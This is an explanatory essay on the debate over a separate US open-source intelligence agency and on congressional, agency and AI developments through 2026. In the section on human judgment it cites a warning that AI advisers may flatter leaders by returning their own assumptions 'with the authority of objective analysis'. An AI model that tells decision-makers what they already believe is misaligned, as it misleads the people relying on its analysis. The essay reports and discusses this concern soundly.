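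People who would strengthen existing units mostly blame working habits. Brian Katz, who directed the CSIS task force's research, wrote that bureaucratic and technical obstacles inside the agencies would slow their adoption of technology. Emily Harding, also of CSIS, expected all-source analysts to resist AI tools for open-source research. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, found that agencies often treat public information as a separate channel, when it should be a foundation for all analysis. They wanted leaders to repeat this point and train a new generation of officers. Another RAND study called for better tools.

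This approach depends on people in secret agencies changing their preferences, which Zegart and Morell said would never happen. The CIA's open-source unit provides some evidence against them. It put a generative AI tool, OSIRIS, into initial operation in 2023, soon after such tools became widely available, so being part of the CIA did not stop it from adopting new technology. This does not show whether analysts gave the tool's output the same weight as a stolen document.

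Advocates of a separate agency give several reasons besides intelligence agencies' preference for secrets. Peter Mattis and Rodney Faraon, both former CIA officers, argue that the volume of open material and the urgency of geopolitical rivalry require a systematic effort. Three former military intelligence officers, Mark Quantock, David Dillow and McDaniel Wicker, think open-source work will gain credibility only when it has a properly trained profession. *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency* (Usher 2024), written in the journal by the retired senior CIA official William Usher, also argues for an agency. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence had asked him to take that side, so the article presents only the case in favor, and the editors arranged for a rejoinder.

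The number of publications supporting a separate agency overstates how many people reached that view independently, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Favere names nine supporters, five of whom contributed to the SCSP report. Usher was its lead author, Mattis contributed text, and Faraon, Zegart and Morell were senior advisers. Usher and colleagues also write that several national security experts consider a new open-source body essential, but the source they cite is SCSP's own interview with Morell.

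Chris Rasmussen, an officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), started its programme of unclassified reports, Tearline. He wants the new agency outside the intelligence community altogether, because he thinks the community will always put classified programmes first. The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances* makes a similar case for an agency with few clearances and extensive remote work, whose reports would circulate widely rather than stay in classified systems. In January 2025, a former head of commercial operations at NGA also argued for a separate agency in the National Security Institute's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security*.

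Rasmussen's position fits Zegart and Morell's premise better than their own does. If a culture of secrecy holds open sources back, a 19th member of the intelligence community would still have to compete with 18 others that share that culture. An agency outside the community would be further from all-source analysts, an objection CSIS raised even to a move to the State Department, which has its own intelligence bureau.

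Favere complains that this debate leaves out what open-source officers argue about among themselves. Their questions include how much to sort and edit raw material before passing it on, which formats will reach colleagues when they need them, and how to use their experts to find gaps in collection across large amounts of data. Above all, they disagree about whether the craft should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, media, culture and history. Prominent reformers tend to write about technology and organisation charts, and few of them have done the job.

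The complaint exposes a gap in Zegart's plan, though it does not apply to Rasmussen, whom Favere herself calls a practitioner. A new agency would have to decide early whom to hire. If it hires engineers in Austin, it has largely decided that its work is data analysis. It would need to recruit elsewhere, and train people for longer, if it wanted staff who can tell when a provincial Chinese newspaper has changed its tone. Zegart focuses on the engineers when she argues for the agency.

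Favere calls senior leaders' failure to settle the matter "a healthy symptom of a functioning system", because nobody has explained the need clearly enough to justify the disruption and cost. But she concludes that half measures are unlikely to work and that open-source leaders should force a decision. She does not say which of the three options it should be.

### Testing the air force analogy

The best case for integration comes from Thomas Fingar's "Evolution, Not Revolution", which does not mention a separate agency. Fingar ran analysis for the DNI from 2005 to 2008. His essay appeared alongside one by Zegart in a forum that Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023) published in *The Future of Intelligence*. None of the contributors knew what the others were writing about, so Fingar was not answering Zegart.

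Fingar agrees that open information matters. He writes that it is at least as important as secrets for most analytical problems, and that "discovering secrets is a small but important part of the mission". But he thinks intelligence is useful only when an analyst fits it to a particular official's needs. The analyst has to know what the official already believes and is trying to do, and when the decision will come. That takes frequent contact and trust, and an analyst who has both should draw on every kind of information, secret or not.

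If Fingar is right, Zegart's proposed offices in Austin and Seattle have a drawback she does not discuss, since their staff would rarely meet the people they serve. Distance would do little harm if the agency only supplied translations, data and tools to analysts elsewhere. But Zegart wants it to interpret unclassified data as well as search it. It would then produce judgments without seeing the secret evidence, and other analysts would have to reconcile those judgments with their own.

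Fingar's experience also gives Zegart some support. In the mid-2000s his office tried to bring more outside experts into the agencies' work but met inertia and counterintelligence objections. The obstacles were "formidable" even though he was the official in charge of analysis. Nearly twenty years later he judged that the community's networks for sharing ideas with outsiders lagged far behind its needs.

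A weakness in the comparison with the air force is that an air force can carry out whole missions of its own, such as bombing a distant factory, while open-source material more often contributes to somebody else's judgment. That seems to be a reason to keep open-source work close to all-source analysts.

Intelligence itself offers better precedents, though. Usher and colleagues describe how the government created the National Security Agency in 1952 to unify the interception of communications, and in 1996 combined its imagery and mapping units in what is now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The 1996 merger included the CIA's own centre for interpreting photographs. Intercepts and images each have their own agency even though they too feed every kind of analysis, so the wide usefulness of open sources is not a decisive objection to giving them an agency.

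Open sources differ from other intelligence sources in access. Anybody can read a foreign newspaper or look through social media, but an analyst needs a specialised agency to intercept a phone call or launch a satellite. The precedents therefore best support an agency for work that individual analysts cannot do themselves, such as buying large datasets, translating at scale and building search tools. They give less support to having the agency interpret the material.

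### What Ukraine showed

Both sides can cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as evidence. Beforehand, private trackers followed the build-up of Russian forces through commercial satellite images and videos posted online. After the invasion, a Stanford team documented atrocities for the United Nations using optical and thermal satellite images, TikTok videos and geolocation tools. Allison Puccioni, a former army imagery analyst who led the team, said in Zegart's essay for Immerman and colleagues that cross-checking such material can establish when and where an event happened and produce something close to classified intelligence.

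This helps the case for an agency, because it shows that open-source work is a craft that needs people who do it full time.

But pictures of tanks near a border could not show whether Vladimir Putin meant to use them. Washington's public warnings drew on secret intelligence, and Zegart credits them with helping to rally Western governments. In a later example she gives, the United States disclosed that senior Russian officers had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons, and China's president, Xi Jinping, then publicly warned against their use. The disclosure may not have prompted Xi's warning, but no commercial satellite could have picked up the officers' conversation. Zegart acknowledges that only secret methods can get inside a foreign leader's circle.

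Ukraine shows how well open and secret material can work together, but it is weaker evidence about where in the government open-source officers belong. The private trackers did their work without a government agency, and Washington made its disclosures through existing agencies.

Zegart and Fingar agree that outside investigators make mistakes, which may be the best practical argument for a larger open-source staff of some kind. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users publicly identified two innocent people as suspects, and news organisations repeated the claim. When this happens in a foreign crisis, intelligence officers have to drop other work to check the story before a policymaker acts on it. Fingar expects that burden to grow as more people publish their own analysis, and do so faster. He would share it by treating outside groups as partners and by contracting out subjects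 such as pandemics, climate and trade, where secret information adds little.

### Buying data about Americans

The term "open source" also covers commercially available information, which is data that anybody can buy. Few people think of this data as public, and it includes records of where people's phones have been. Since 2018 American police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but a government agency may be able to buy similar records from a data broker. The objection to a powerful open-source agency is that it would have every reason to buy as much of this data as it could, and that calling the data open would hide how much it reveals about people who never agreed to share it with the government.

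In her interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, Zegart replied by proposing to start with foreign data, which does not raise the constitutional questions that Americans' social media posts do. For data about Americans, she wants guardrails on collection and use, but she does not specify the rules. She says laws alone will not be enough because people have to trust the government with the data, and that trust requires oversight.

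The foreign-first approach works for Chinese procurement notices or Russian news broadcasts, but less well for a broker's file of phone locations. Such a file may include Americans as well as foreigners, and officials would have to examine the records to find out which ones they should not have.

Outsourcing could make the privacy problem worse. Stoff argues for a consortium partly because companies can use commercial data that agencies are legally barred from using. If the consortium passed on information about particular Americans, the government would bypass a restriction meant to protect them. Usher and colleagues would include experts on privacy and civil liberties on Os-N-Tel's small staff, but those experts would work for the organization acquiring the data. Congress could supervise a single agency more easily because its purchases would be in one place, but only if the other 18 agencies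 stopped buying their own data.

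## What Congress and the agencies did, 2019 to 2026

Congress has not created an open-source agency. There were still 18 intelligence agencies in July 2026, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), and the main open-source unit has stayed at the CIA. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of U.S. Intelligence*, an opinion piece, proposes building a government-wide centre around that unit and stopping the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) from buying their own datasets.

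Congress also did not set up the blue-ribbon commission that Zegart and Morell wanted. The National Security Commission on AI was similar, but Congress had created it in 2018, the year before their article. In August 2026, members of the House Intelligence Committee published their own review of the post-9/11 reforms, *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, partly to guide future changes.

Officials took many smaller steps that resemble Zegart and Morell's proposals. Zegart does not claim to have been the first to see the problem, so the resemblance is weak evidence that she or Morell caused any of these steps.

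### Reports and strategies

In October 2020 a House intelligence subcommittee chaired by Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, published a report on innovation, *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*. It covered research, procurement and technical staff, many of the same subjects as the 2019 article. By then many people inside and outside government were complaining about these problems.

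Zegart was more directly involved with the AI commission, as an adviser. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the agencies to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025. Zegart wanted a separate agency for open-source intelligence, but the commission recommended leaving that work with existing agencies under a coordinated, federated approach.

The August 2023 National Intelligence Strategy was closer to what Zegart and Morell had wanted than the 2019 version, which they had found complacent. It stressed open-source data, common standards that make data easier to find and share, and faster purchasing. Kimber wrote that the government seemed to be "thinking along lines similar to Zegart's recommendations", though this similarity does not show that Zegart influenced the strategy.

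The best evidence of influence, though circumstantial, is the post of open-source executive for the intelligence community, in the Office of the DNI. In October 2023 Jason Barrett became the first person to hold it. He coordinates open-source work across the agencies, plans investment, sets standards and oversees the rules on commercially available information, according to *Jason Barrett*, a profile by INSA, an intelligence industry association. Zegart's task force at CSIS had proposed such a post as an interim measure, and its former co-chair, Avril Haines, was DNI when Barrett took the job.

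On 8 March 2024 the Office of the DNI and the CIA released an open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026, as CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) records. The *IC OSINT Strategy* has four aims:

- coordinate data purchases and share more of the results
- manage open-source collection jointly
- develop new tools
- train the next generation of open-source officers

The plan divides leadership among three officials: a functional manager for the discipline, a manager for the defence agencies, and Barrett. Zegart and Morell had wanted one organisation with its own budget. CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* praised the plan but noted that the agencies had still not decided where open-source work belonged.

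Zegart would take the objection further. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that the agencies "can't just add more open-source intelligence and stir", because open sources also bring in outside investigators with their own incentives and weaknesses. The strategy calls partnerships with industry and universities essential, but its four aims are mostly about how the agencies handle material among themselves.

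Barrett's office then issued standards for open-source work, which he called "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. No successor to the strategy was evident by early December 2026, with its term about to end. The strategy's official page, ODNI's *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, is on an archived site that ODNI no longer updates. Barrett's post survived the change of administration, and he still held it in February 2026, when he appeared on a panel described in the House Intelligence Committee's *OSINT Subcommittee Member Rep. Perry Joins Recorded Future’s Public Sector Intelligence Forum* (2026).

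### Open sources in Congress

In February 2025 the House Intelligence Committee formed a subcommittee on open-source intelligence, chaired by Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican. It oversees the agencies' open-source programmes and policies and authorises their budgets (House Intelligence Committee, *Open-Source Intelligence (OSINT) Subcommittee*). Members began with fact-finding. In April 2025 they met four companies, including the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future and Reality Defender, which detects deepfakes (House Intelligence Committee, *OSINT Subcommittee Chair Wagner Holds Industry Roundtable on Open Source Intelligence*, 2025). The next month they watched a demonstration at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

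Legislation has been harder. Each year Congress tries to pass an intelligence authorization act, which approves the agencies' spending and sets rules for them. The House version for fiscal 2026 contained major open-source reforms, but negotiators dropped them from the final law, Federal News Network reported. The intelligence division of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has sections on AI, biotechnology and China, but none on open sources. Some open-source requirements may still apply, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* also requires the agencies to follow directions in both committees' reports and in a classified annex.

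The House committee tried again in July 2026 with more modest measures. Its fiscal 2027 bill would require the DNI to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open sources and how many people it assigns to them, figures needed to settle the argument over money. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) also wants less duplication and an evaluation of "services of common concern", meaning work that one office would do for all the agencies. That is a small step towards a central provider of data and tools.

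The same bill would restrict openness in one respect, by enforcing limits on satellite companies with government contracts to stop them from releasing images that could harm national security. Private analysts like those who identified the explosion at Natanz depend on commercial images and could lose access to some of them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill has no section on open sources, judging by its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would create a fellowship that sends intelligence officers to technology companies and brings them back, which is half of Zegart and Morell's idea of "ambassadors" between government and industry. But it would repeal the laws behind the intelligence community's Innovation Unit, chief data officer and Foreign Languages Program.

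Even a requirement written into law may have little effect. The fiscal 2025 act required the DNI and the defence secretary to set up a group to collect lessons from the war in Ukraine. According to the explanatory statement, they had not done so a year later, and the agencies had not responded to repeated inquiries from Congress.

### AI at work

OSIRIS, the CIA's generative AI tool, digests open-source material and helps analysts find the most important parts, according to The Record's coverage of the 2024 strategy. The agencies also use AI to process large amounts of video and imagery, Emily Harding writes in CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*. NGA, which took over the image-analysis part of the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2023, does much of this work.

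Harding thinks the next gain will come from using AI on text, if the system can show its sources and protect secrets. She thinks a program that could summarise ten years of a foreign leader's speeches in ten minutes would be invaluable, but extremely dangerous if it falsely reported that a coup was being prepared.

Public accounts give no error rate for the CIA's tool. The fiscal 2026 act requires every agency to track and evaluate how its AI performs. The committees expect agencies to test systems in real conditions, record the source of the training data when it is available, and set rules for when to retrain a system or stop using it. These are sensible requirements, but the public may never see the results.

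In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, this helped produce and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace they put at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 38 days, American forces carried out 13,000 strikes, about 340 a day.

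These figures measure speed, not how many of the proposed targets were wrong or how often officers rejected one. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, but the pace still strongly tempts each of them to accept what the system proposes. Kane and Chaudhry warn about this tendency, known as automation bias, because the models' output sounds confident and includes precise coordinates.

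Their own evidence of error comes from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark for invented answers. Leading models made things up on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions, and on up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. The benchmark tested older models and did not test targeting, so its results are a reason to measure Maven's errors but do not show how often Maven makes them.

The Pentagon has instead shortened the time available for measurement. Its January 2026 AI strategy called for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, and a presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand. The memorandum also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but it did not name an office to check this or direct money to the work. The Senate's bill would require the DNI to review how the intelligence agencies use AI in lethal targeting, label AI output used in that targeting,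 and tell Congress about novel uses of AI before an agency deploys them.

### Companies that sell, on conditions

Zegart and Morell complained in 2019 about Google's refusal to work on AI for weapons. That refusal concerned Project Maven. By 2026 companies were willing to supply the Pentagon's most secret networks, and the argument was about the terms. Anthropic tried to enforce limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and a dispute followed. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to provide frontier models on those networks from one to eight.

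This is at least part of the partnership Zegart and Morell asked for. It also raises a question they did not address, which is whether a company may decide how the government uses its product. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon depends less on any one, so a single company will find it harder to insist on limits. If officials want such limits to last, Congress or the agencies will have to write them.

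The intelligence committees mostly want closer ties with AI companies. The House bill would significantly increase spending on frontier models for intelligence and cyber work. The Senate committee favours faster security clearances, or one-off secret briefings, for leading AI companies and researchers, so they can learn how foreign governments are trying to steal or misuse their systems. Both committees rely on a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. Haines had appointed one, but Federal News Network could not establish whether anyone was doing the job in July 2026.

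### Whether people still judge better

Zegart's division of labour, in which programs find things and people work out what they mean, has weakened since she proposed it. Forecasting is the easiest kind of judgment to score, and in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before.

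Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025.

An intelligence analyst's job is wider than answering contest questions. Contestants were given their questions, and the organisers could check each answer within months. An analyst often has to notice that a question needs asking, and may never learn whether a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions was correct. The results also do not cover forecasting from secret evidence. But estimating how likely an event is from public information is a large part of what analysts do, and people no longer have a clear advantage over AI at it.

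In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate to officers, who see things on their behalf and then make sense of them. A president who relies on an analyst has therefore already delegated some judgment. If the analyst hands some of that judgment to a machine, the president needs to know which part and who has checked it.

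Human judgment also has a mixed record. Harding recounts that Israel had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before 7 October 2023. Months before the attack, a young analyst reported that a Hamas exercise matched the plan. An Israeli red team issued four warnings. Israel had collected the evidence and some of its analysts had read it correctly, but decision-makers did not believe them.

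Israel's case casts some doubt on Zegart's hope that AI red cells would correct analysts' assumptions, because Israel already had a red team and its warnings were not enough. A machine's warnings might get more attention than a junior analyst's, or they might be easier to ignore.

It might also agree too readily. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis" (Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*). A forecasting contest would not reveal this problem, because the organisers give every entrant the same neutral question, whereas a president can ask a leading question with no analyst present to object.

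### Who looks for foreign influence now

After the failure of 2016, the government set up several units to find foreign influence campaigns. The FBI formed a Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, founded in 2018, began countering false claims about elections. Congress expanded the mission of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2022.

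The second Trump administration dismantled much of this in 2025, arguing that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force, and the cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, announced she would wind down her office's centre and move its core work elsewhere.

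Companies still look for foreign influence campaigns. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked. Some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appear to have attracted little attention.

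OpenAI could see the operators preparing their material, which American agencies could not do in 2016. But it sees only what happens on its own service, and a hostile government can avoid that by running a freely available model on its own computers. OpenAI also chooses what to publish. The public learned of these campaigns from the company, though the agencies may have detected them too. The Senate's bill would help the agencies and AI developers combine what they know, through a three-year pilot in which an NSA centre shares intelligence about threats with the developers.

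### Cuts and political pressure

Gabbard, who has since left, cut the Office of the DNI's staff by about 40% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, pledged to cut more than 1,000 positions over several years. A smaller DNI office could suit critics who thought it had grown too large, and The Cipher Brief's opinion piece supports a leaner intelligence community. But the reforms of 2023 and 2024 depended on that office to coordinate open-source work because no separate agency existed to do it.

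The administration also dismissed senior analysts, including some at the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. At least two of them had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. The Straits Times reports that Gabbard's office revoked the security clearances of current and former officials, and that cooperation between the agencies and with Congress broke down as a result.

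Himes, who led the 2020 innovation report and will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, says that analysts now hesitate to write about controversial subjects. He has read a legally required survey and says it showed that the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. Himes is a Democrat preparing to investigate a Republican administration, and the public cannot check his account of the survey. The dismissals are on record, though, and could make analysts more cautious even without proof of the motive.

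Congress has since given analytic objectivity a modest protection that was missing from the 2019 article. The fiscal 2026 act makes the surveys of analytic objectivity annual. It also requires five agencies to run their own surveys at least once a year for two years, asking analysts whether they see bias or politicisation and whether they reported it. The agencies must send the findings to the intelligence committees. The surveys cannot stop a president from firing an analyst, but they give a committee a starting point for an investigation.

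### What the authors say now

Morell still supported a new open-source intelligence body in 2024. Zegart is finishing a second book on political risk with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, mostly about what businesses can learn from national security.

*How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) summarises an October 2026 podcast in which Zegart discussed how the intelligence agencies could keep up. She worries that private companies now have more expertise in the most advanced technologies than governments do. She thinks the resulting blind spots could expose the United States to a technological "Pearl Harbor" by a rival such as China. In 2019, she and Morell mainly feared that technology companies would refuse to help. She now also wants somebody independent to test what the companies build.
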